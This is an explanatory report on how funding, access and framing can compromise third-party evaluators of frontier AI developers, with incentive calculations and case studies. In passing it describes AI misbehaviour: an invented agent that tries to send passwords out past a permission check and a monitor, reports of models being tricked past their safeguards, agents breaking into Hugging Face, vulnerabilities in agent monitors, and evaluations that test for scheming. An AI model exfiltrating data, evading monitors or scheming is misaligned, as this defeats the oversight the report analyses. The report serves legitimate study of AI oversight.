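# Capture and framing drift in third-party AI evaluators and auditors

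## What third-party evaluators do and what capture and framing drift mean

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or examine its safety claims and practices. They write for people who cannot check these things themselves, such as governments, customers and other researchers. The developer usually decides which evaluators get access, what they see and how long they have. An evaluator that works on those terms for several years might come to describe the developer's risks much as the developer does, and outside readers would have little chance of noticing.

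Capture means that an evaluator's judgments or reports serve the developer's interests at the expense of the public that relies on them. Framing drift occurs when an evaluator's successive reports move towards the developer's way of presenting matters without evidence to justify the change. "Framing drift" is a working label, not an established term, and no study appears to have measured it in AI evaluators over time. The available evidence consists of a small number of published reviews and disclosures, and a much longer record from older fields such as financial auditing.

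### Kinds of evaluation, from the outside in

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, reserves "third-party" for researchers who have no contract with the company whose system they study. It calls contracted evaluators second-party and allows for grey areas in between. By that standard, many of the best-known evaluators are second-party, because they get access to unreleased models only under an agreement with the developer. Companies and newspapers still call them third-party.

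In the most distant form of the work, the evaluator tests the model from outside by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. In November 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes published their first joint test of this kind, run on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks for non-experts and 36% of those for cybersecurity apprentices, and that testers could trick it into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked.

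The British body is now called the UK AI Security Institute. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Transluce is a research nonprofit. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR he estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

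Evaluators also review risk reports, in which developers assess the dangers of their models. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and in October 2026 SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, considers this a different job from testing, because a reviewer analyses evidence, most of it supplied by the company, rather than generating facts. He suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that matter, which would leave the reviewer several steps removed from whoever ran the tests. The reviewer also starts from a text in which the developer has chosen the questions and their order.

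In a formal audit, an auditor checks a developer against a stated standard and gives an opinion, as an accountant does on a set of books. Frontier AI has had few such audits so far. When Buck Shlegeris classified existing third-party work, the two entries closest to an audit were proposals: compliance reviews from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a scale of assurance levels from Miles Brundage and colleagues.

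Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives them the job of verifying that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. By mid-October, METR had six people inside Anthropic with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Commercial firms also do this work. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is an evaluator at Anthropic.

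OpenAI has given Apollo a more bounded task, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion of the developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. An outside tester could do little to check these claims, because that requires OpenAI's training data, its records of internal use and conversations with its engineers.

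### One finding on its way to the public

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on the speed of progress at Anthropic gives a fairly full picture of how a finding spreads. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff.

The analysis used benchmark scores, which Anthropic combines into a single scale, its own version of an index by the research institute Epoch AI. The speed of progress is the rate at which the newest models climb that scale. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model (the document that accompanies a release). METR got 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the higher figure to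 its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. The choice of which models to count had therefore changed the figure before anyone chose words to describe it.

METR's central conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It warned that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also had informal polls in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, since employees had answered with little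 effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. An evaluator could have led with 12 or 1.7 instead and still quoted a genuine figure.

METR then read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator with only the public version could not have compared the two.

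The last change came from redaction. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Readers still got METR's conclusions, but without the means to test them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

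Buck Shlegeris calls this arrangement, in which a conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state, "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult. Sometimes the developer can also edit the wording. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

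### Capture, framing and drift

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where it describes agencies that end up serving the industries they oversee, which can happen without bribes or lies. For AI, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and can communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. The paper takes up Meredith Whittaker's idea of structural capture, in which researchers who depend on a company's resources feel an implicit pressure, even without censorship, to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

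Framing is the choice of which facts, comparisons, causes and words to put forward. It can change a reader's conclusion even when every sentence is true. In an invented example, an evaluator runs an AI agent 400 times inside a closed test environment, and in six runs the agent tries to send a file of passwords to an outside server. Each time, the agent gets past a permission check and an automated monitor raises no alarm, but a network filter blocks the transfer. The evaluator could truthfully write either that existing safeguards contained every attempt or that only the last of three safeguards stopped them.

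Suppose the developer runs this agent 100,000 times a day, and the network filter misses one attempt in a thousand. The tested rate would produce 1,500 attempts a day. A reader of "contained by existing safeguards" may picture three working barriers. If that reader assumes that the permission check and the monitor each miss one attempt in ten, independently of each other, the expected number of leaks is 1,500 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.015 a day, which is about one every two months. A reader of "stopped only by the last safeguard" will leave out the first two barriers and get 1.5 a day. The second estimate is a hundred times the first, though neither report contains a false statement. The second may be too high, because six cases are too few to prove that the first two barriers always fail.

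Suppose next that the evaluator's first report on this developer uses the harsher wording and its third report, a year later, uses the milder one. Whether this apparent framing drift is real depends on what happened between the two reports.

The developer may have repaired the monitor, so that it now catches five in six attempts before they reach the filter. In that case, the milder wording is accurate, and the evaluator agrees with the developer because the developer is right. McCandlish said that many of METR's November conclusions matched his own. That agreement alone is not evidence against METR, because both had seen the same internal scores and METR had criticized Anthropic's public account in the same piece of work.

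Or the evaluator may have overlooked the monitor's alerts in the logs the first time and corrected the mistake in the later report. Evaluators do revise their views when they see better data. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, whereas Anthropic had been saying for some time that its models were speeding up its research. After the investigation, METR's view was closer to Anthropic's and also more alarmed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The data explain METR's shift without any need to assume capture.

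If an evaluator was biased from the start and its first report already had the milder wording, comparing that report with its third will show no change, however slanted both may be. Such a bias need not come from the contract. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The way to find a constant bias is to give the same evidence to another evaluator with a different background.

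Redaction can also look like drift. A developer may remove details of the monitor's failure from the public report because they would help attackers exploit it, making the report milder than the previous one. The private report, which only the evaluator, the developer or an oversight body sees, may still describe the failure in full. Comparing the two versions could quickly show that the evaluator hasn't changed its view, but someone who sees only the public one might reasonably suspect that the evaluator has become more lenient.

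This makes capture hard to prove from agreement. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a captured evaluator is to agree with the developer, divided by how likely an uncaptured one is to agree. Suppose a captured evaluator writes "contained" 90% of the time whatever the facts are, while an uncaptured one writes it 80% of the time if the developer has repaired the monitor and 20% of the time if it has not. (These numbers are invented too.) If the developer repaired the monitor, a finding of "contained" multiplies the odds of capture by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. If it did not, the factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Growing agreement with a developer is therefore evidence of capture only to the extent that the facts don't explain it. But most readers know whether the monitor works only because the evaluator told them. To check whether the facts explain the agreement,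 they need another source, such as an incident that somebody else investigated or private records that later become public.

### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Within a few weeks, developers promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He argued that promises to slow down need someone to verify them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as a partner, and on the same day more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a public letter that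 embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies promise to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

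On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less access than Altman promised in September. Amodei (2026) has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators. For now Anthropic and OpenAI pick the organisations that examine them, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

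## How money and the need for future access create dependence

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and pays METR nothing, but both depend on the company for access. Dependence can come from fees, free access, donors, other business with the developer or the hope of being invited back, and the source affects what the developer can control.

A developer that pays for an evaluation decides how large the contract is and whether to offer another. The crudest arrangement would tie payment to the result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists contingent pay among the matters that AEF-1 covers, but a developer that pays a fixed fee can still decline to renew. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?"

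Many evaluators also get free use of a developer's models, often as usage credits. An evaluator with enough money could buy the same access to a publicly sold model, but an unreleased model isn't for sale, so the developer decides whether and how early evaluators can test it. Evaluators also need the developer's employees to answer their questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, CNBC reported. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would deprive evaluators of information whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

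A donor who owns part of an AI company can decide whether an evaluator is able to pay its staff, but not whether it gets access to the company's models. The donor's money would help the developer only if the donor wanted lenient reports or the evaluator suspected as much. Other business with the developer, such as consulting or selling its products, gives the evaluator a stake in the developer's success even if nobody makes a threat.

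The hope of another invitation matters more to an evaluator when few other developers offer access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised evaluators and a few developers that take part voluntarily. A developer can stop without giving a reason. But one that has publicly promised independent evaluation would struggle to replace METR at short notice, so the scarcity of evaluators gives them some bargaining power too.

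### What a harsh report costs

Suppose an evaluator values continued access to a developer at 10 units, counting money, research opportunities and influence together. It expects to lose that access with a probability of 5% after a mild report and 25% after a harsh one. Harshness then costs it (0.25 − 0.05) × 10 = 2 units in expectation. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Most of those 10 units come from future years. If a year of access is worth 2 units and the evaluator values each further year at 80% of the one before, the total is 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + … = 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. An evaluator that does one job and expects no others has no future access to lose.

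A loss of 2 units for a harsh report probably won't make an honest evaluator lie about a clear result, but it can decide a close case. Suppose the evaluator gains 5 units, in reputation and self-respect, if its wording proves right and nothing if it proves wrong. If *q* is its probability that the harsh wording is right, the harsh report is worth 5*q* − 2 and the mild one is worth 5(1 − *q*). The harsh report is worth more only if *q* is above 70%, compared with 50% if no access were at stake. An evaluator that is 60% sure of the harsh reading would therefore publish the mild one.

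The threshold changes with the evaluator's circumstances:

| Circumstances | Expected cost of harshness | Confidence needed for the harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, access worth 10 | 0.20 × 10 = 2 | 70% |
| Five developers, access to each worth 2, only the criticised one reacts | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 | 54% |
| The same five, but the risk of losing each of the other four also rises by 10 percentage points | 0.4 + 4 × 0.10 × 2 = 1.2 | 62% |
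| One developer, but guaranteed funding secures 6 of the 10 units | 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 | 58% |
| One developer, evaluator with a reputation for severity, so the risk goes from 20% to 25% | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 55% |

Having several clients does most to make an evaluator less dependent on each one when the clients react to its reports independently. The benefit shrinks if a developer reads a harsh report on a competitor and wonders what the same evaluator would write about its own models, as it may well do.

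Guaranteed funding protects salaries but does not secure future access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a separate fund administrator pay evaluators for reaching milestones, without seeing their findings. Their pay would then not depend on what they found, but they would still depend on the developer for access unless they had a right to it that the developer could not withdraw.

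An evaluator with a reputation for severity can write freely because the developer already expects harsh reports. But its risk of losing access is 20% even after a mild report, and the developer may prefer never to invite it. If developers choose evaluators this way, published reports will come disproportionately from lenient organisations, even if none of them softens its reports. Developers do have a reason to invite severe evaluators, because praise from them is more valuable than praise from lenient ones.

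The same calculation can produce framing drift. Suppose that over three years the evaluator hires more people and builds a research programme around its access, so that access is now worth 20 units. A harsh report now loses it 4 units, and the confidence it needs before writing one rises to 90%. An evaluator that was 75% sure would have written a harsh report in the first year but writes a mild one in the third, although its view of the model is the same.

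All this assumes that developers punish harsh reports, and there is little public evidence either way. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a March 2026 exercise in which a METR staff member found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The finding did not end the relationship, as METR published four more pieces on Anthropic's models or risk reports between May and November. But a developer can fix a vulnerability and has good reason to want to hear about it. It gains less from an evaluator's conclusion that its public account was misleading, and too little time has passed since November to tell how Anthropic will respond to that.

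Developers do not always prefer mild findings. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about what a model can do may serve as advertising, because a model capable of scheming or serious cyberattacks must also be powerful. He thinks developers can promote such results through the access they grant and the tests they feature in their system cards. If so, the pressure towards mildness should fall mainly on findings about safeguards and conduct, and a captured evaluator could publish frightening capability scores for years and still treat the company leniently on both.

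### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the broadest picture so far. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers had done 68% of the 519 evaluations in-house, which leaves about 166 from outside, or a little over two per system card.

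The same outside evaluators appeared in the system cards of different developers, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Their funding came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found this pattern significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were paired at random.

One funder's change of priorities could therefore affect several evaluators at once, and evaluators who seem to confirm each other may rely on the same donors. This does not mean that the donors influenced any result. A new field often depends on the few people who took an interest early, and the comparison with chance cannot distinguish that explanation from a more worrying one. The count also treats a brief test and a months-long investigation alike, and it leaves out work that no system card cites. Developers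 write their own system cards, so the sample already reflects their choices.

The researchers could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, which can leave out a lot, as a well-known case shows. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

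In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. Until around the time of the o3 launch, its contract had barred it from disclosing that OpenAI was its funder and could see much of the problem set. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Later that month, Epoch said in a fuller statement that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back.

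Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result is not evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. There is also no sign that Epoch wrote easier problems to please OpenAI. But OpenAI's money did buy a period of silence about the funding, during which readers of the o3 result had no reason to ask about the arrangement.

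### METR's donations and free access

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It took no payment from OpenAI for its part in the report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide reported. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

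METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, a rule set out in its *Why donate?*. METR was once less strict. In an undated fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

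Her other example, free model access, still applies. She wrote that several developers let METR use their models for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. METR now acknowledges "significant free tokens" from AI companies. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, mentioned computing credits and non-public access but noted that METR had no formal arrangements with commitments to provide access. Developers can stop providing access they have not committed to provide. To judge how much of METR's work relies on these gifts, a reader would need to know the value of what each developer gives.

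METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, could probably afford to pay list prices for public models, but money would not have bought it the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of roughly $38 million for a joint effort with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because commitments can cover several years.

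Barnes' post also explains why an evaluator like METR needs large donors. METR recruits people who could work at the companies it assesses, so it must compete with the salaries those companies offer. As the companies grow richer, staying independent of them becomes more expensive, and fewer donors can afford to fund it.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture's ties to Anthropic go well beyond the evaluation contract. In December 2025, nine months before it named Accenture as an evaluator, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use the programming tool Claude Code, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment to date. The companies also planned to develop products together for banks, healthcare and the public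 sector.

A month later Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty, which had more than 400 AI specialists, and make Faculty's chief executive Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty was already working on AI safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026).

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. That figure is for capacity in general and is not Accenture's fee. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was paying its evaluator directly while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic justified this by saying that the work was urgent and that there was no settled system for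 funding it.

The researchers' letter of 18 September asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, AFP reported. On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet that condition. Anthropic might retaliate against Accenture for a harsh report. Accenture also sells its clients services built on Claude, so a report that Claude behaves dangerously could put off those clients without any action by Anthropic. Suppose the evaluator in the example above also has related business worth 30 units, and a harsh report would shrink it by a tenth. That adds 3 units to the original cost of 2. The threshold is then 100%, and the evaluator never does better by writing the harsh report, however strong the evidence.

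Accenture's size offers some protection. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, and an average of $200 million a year (a fifth of $1 billion) would be about 0.3% of that. A scandal over a false assurance might cost it more than losing Anthropic would. Enron likewise provided less than 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2000. It paid the firm about $52 million that year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Yet a reader of Buck's post on third-party assessment, who compared evaluators' position with Andersen's, said Andersen had stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose. Enron mattered far more to the office and partners who served it than to the firm as a whole. By the same reasoning, the share of Faculty's work that comes from Anthropic is probably a better guide to dependence than the share of Accenture's.

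The agreement allows for more clients. Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic's fees but would do little about the business group.

### Shared donors and staff

On 28 November 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, extended the criticism to evaluators that take no money from developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had issued the September letter. He argues that many of them belong to one network, which grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have made risks from AI a priority. In this network, wealthy people invest in AI companies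 and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

His examples include Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Pooled funds run by Longview are among METR's donors. So are donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. (Bak-Coleman charted these links with extensive help from AI, and asks readers to report errors.)

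He judges whether such links matter by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a conflict. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, with a charity in between funded by their investors, and expects most people to answer yes. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence over its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP.

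One reply is that philanthropic money does not come from the developer. Anthropic cannot cancel a grant from the Packard Foundation, and a donor who dislikes a report cannot bar METR from Anthropic's offices. An evaluator with its own donors is in the guaranteed-funding row of the table, which is better than the developer controlling both money and access. This answers the charge that developers pay METR, but it only partly answers Bak-Coleman, because METR's rule covers donations from company employees and does not mention investors, who also gain when a company's value rises.

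Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of these investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that the problem is the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and that public trust matters as well as actual influence. But influence and public trust are separate concerns. Moving a stake into a charity removes much of the donor's personal gain but may do nothing for public trust. Once a former employee has sold her shares, they can no longer affect what she earns from a report, though people may still doubt her.

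It is also unclear which way these donors would push. Many of them fund evaluators because they think AI is dangerous, and Bak-Coleman himself dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". If METR's donors and staff share an exaggerated fear of AI, its reports may be biased towards alarm, which does not obviously serve Anthropic. Capture would require the shared background to make METR more lenient towards the company. Alarm and leniency could occur together, for instance if an evaluator was alarmed about AI in general but trusted Anthropic to handle it better than others. Leicht points to another interest, since many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to require evaluations. That gives the network a reason to promote evaluation, but not necessarily to favour any particular developer.

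Responding to the comparison with Andersen, Buck wrote that Redwood Research is mostly not in Andersen's position, because it does not rely much on official relationships with developers. Losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". If access is worth 1 unit to Redwood instead of the 10 in the earlier calculation, Redwood loses 0.2 units from a harsh report. Buck is describing his own organisation, but his account is plausible for one that can do much of its research without a developer's permission.

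Redwood still needs donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, puts its revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may overstate the decline in its funding, because a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant as income in a single year. Even so, an organisation with accounts like these has to care what a few donors think. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

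Any of these ties could give someone influence over an evaluator, but none of this evidence shows that anyone used it. METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report in November despite its links to people with money in Anthropic, but nobody outside METR knows what it would have written without those links. To find out whether ties change reports, someone would have to give the same evidence to evaluators with different ties, or change how evaluators get their work and pay and see whether their findings change. Researchers did the latter with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but there has been no comparable experiment in AI.

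## How evaluators come to work within the developer's questions and terms

An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can still adopt the developer's view of what matters. Before the evaluator starts work, the developer has usually decided what the danger is, how much of it is acceptable and which tests are relevant. Those decisions can shape the evaluator's report even if nobody pressures the evaluator.

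### From threat to agreement in five steps

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier AI, describes the usual procedure. The developer names a severe threat, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a threshold, a level of capability that calls for extra safeguards. It then tests the model against the threshold, adds safeguards if the model crosses it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators can help with the tests or the safeguards, at whatever stage and in whatever depth the developer thinks most useful.

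An evaluator can inherit the threat definition, the threshold, the tests and the claim from the developer, as in this invented case. A developer worries that people will use its model to attack hospital computer networks. It defines the threat as an amateur working alone and sets the threshold at success in 20 of 40 simulated attacks, with one attempt at each. The model completes 14, or 35%, and the developer writes the claim that the model "does not give amateurs a dangerous ability to attack hospitals". It gives an evaluator the results for the version it plans to release and asks whether they support the claim. The evaluator reruns the tests, gets 15 successes and agrees.

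The evaluator ran a real check and reported it honestly. But a criminal group with its own experts might get far more out of the model than an amateur would, and nobody tested that. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%. The true figure would be lower, since some of the tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries. At $20 an attempt, each success would cost about $57 on average. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends considering the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can still matter when retries are cheap.

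The developer in the example also chose which version of the model the evaluator saw. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

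The threshold may be the easiest of these choices to overlook. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats, even when the models' scores seem strong. An evaluator who only has to say whether a score is below the threshold has little reason to ask who set it.

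Starting from the developer's questions often makes sense, because the developer knows its system best and may well have picked the right threat. An evaluator that examines those choices and accepts them has not been captured. But if the evaluator reports only that it agrees, readers can't tell whether it examined the choices.

### Producers and reviewers

Buck distinguishes producers, who write their own assessment, from reviewers, who respond to one the developer wrote. In a table, he classifies thirteen kinds of project, some of them only proposals, by this distinction and by his distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. In all six that only generate facts, the evaluator is a producer. The three in which the evaluator is purely a reviewer all involve analysing evidence. One of these is METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, and another includes an outside review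 of Google DeepMind's case that its model was unable to scheme.

A reviewer that analyses evidence inherits the most, since the developer has already taken the first four steps. But people who analyse evidence can also be producers. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute score developers without generating new facts about their models, but the raters choose the questions. The choices usually fall roughly like this:

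| Kind of work | Who picks the threat and threshold | Who writes the claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a developer's risk report | Developer | Developer | Mostly the developer |
| Running the developer's tests again | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, using the developer's questions |
| Running the evaluator's own tests | Evaluator, though the threshold is often the developer's | Evaluator | Evaluator, on a model the developer supplies |
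| Rating developers from outside | Evaluator | Evaluator | Mostly what developers publish |

The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in reviewers who work "within the developer's framework rather than proposing new approaches", because they can find where the developer's methods systematically over- or underestimate a risk. They might notice that a test meant to measure the ability to build a biological weapon really measures general knowledge of microbiology. They can also catch a developer treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that such reviews miss errors that appear only when someone runs the tests, and that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they actually work. A reviewer who stays within the developer's framework can also criticize the evidence severely without ever asking whether the developer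 picked the right threat.

Evaluators who produce new evidence can also inherit the developer's questions. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. It found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across those requests, and it used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to strengthen the attack. The result was unfavorable to OpenAI, but testing with OpenAI's requests could not show whether they included the ones that matter most. UK AISI says that third-party evaluations often get their legitimacy from independence, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

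Even a producer may have to work within limits set by the developer. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the first phase OpenAI agreed to covers only the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, although METR can set its own priorities within that run. He also points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

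Talking to a developer's employees is one way for evaluators to learn what lies outside an evaluation's scope. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing". She criticised OpenAI for giving evaluators very narrow scopes and no access to its internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

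### Testing safety claims one by one

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. The proposal covers the risk that people lose control of AI because the AI schemes.

This design has the advantage of making claims specific enough to disprove. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe, but an evaluator can disprove the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use by finding one attempt. The evaluator also knows what to ask for when a claim is specific, in this case the records of internal use. If the developer's claims are public, readers can see which ones the evaluator rejected.

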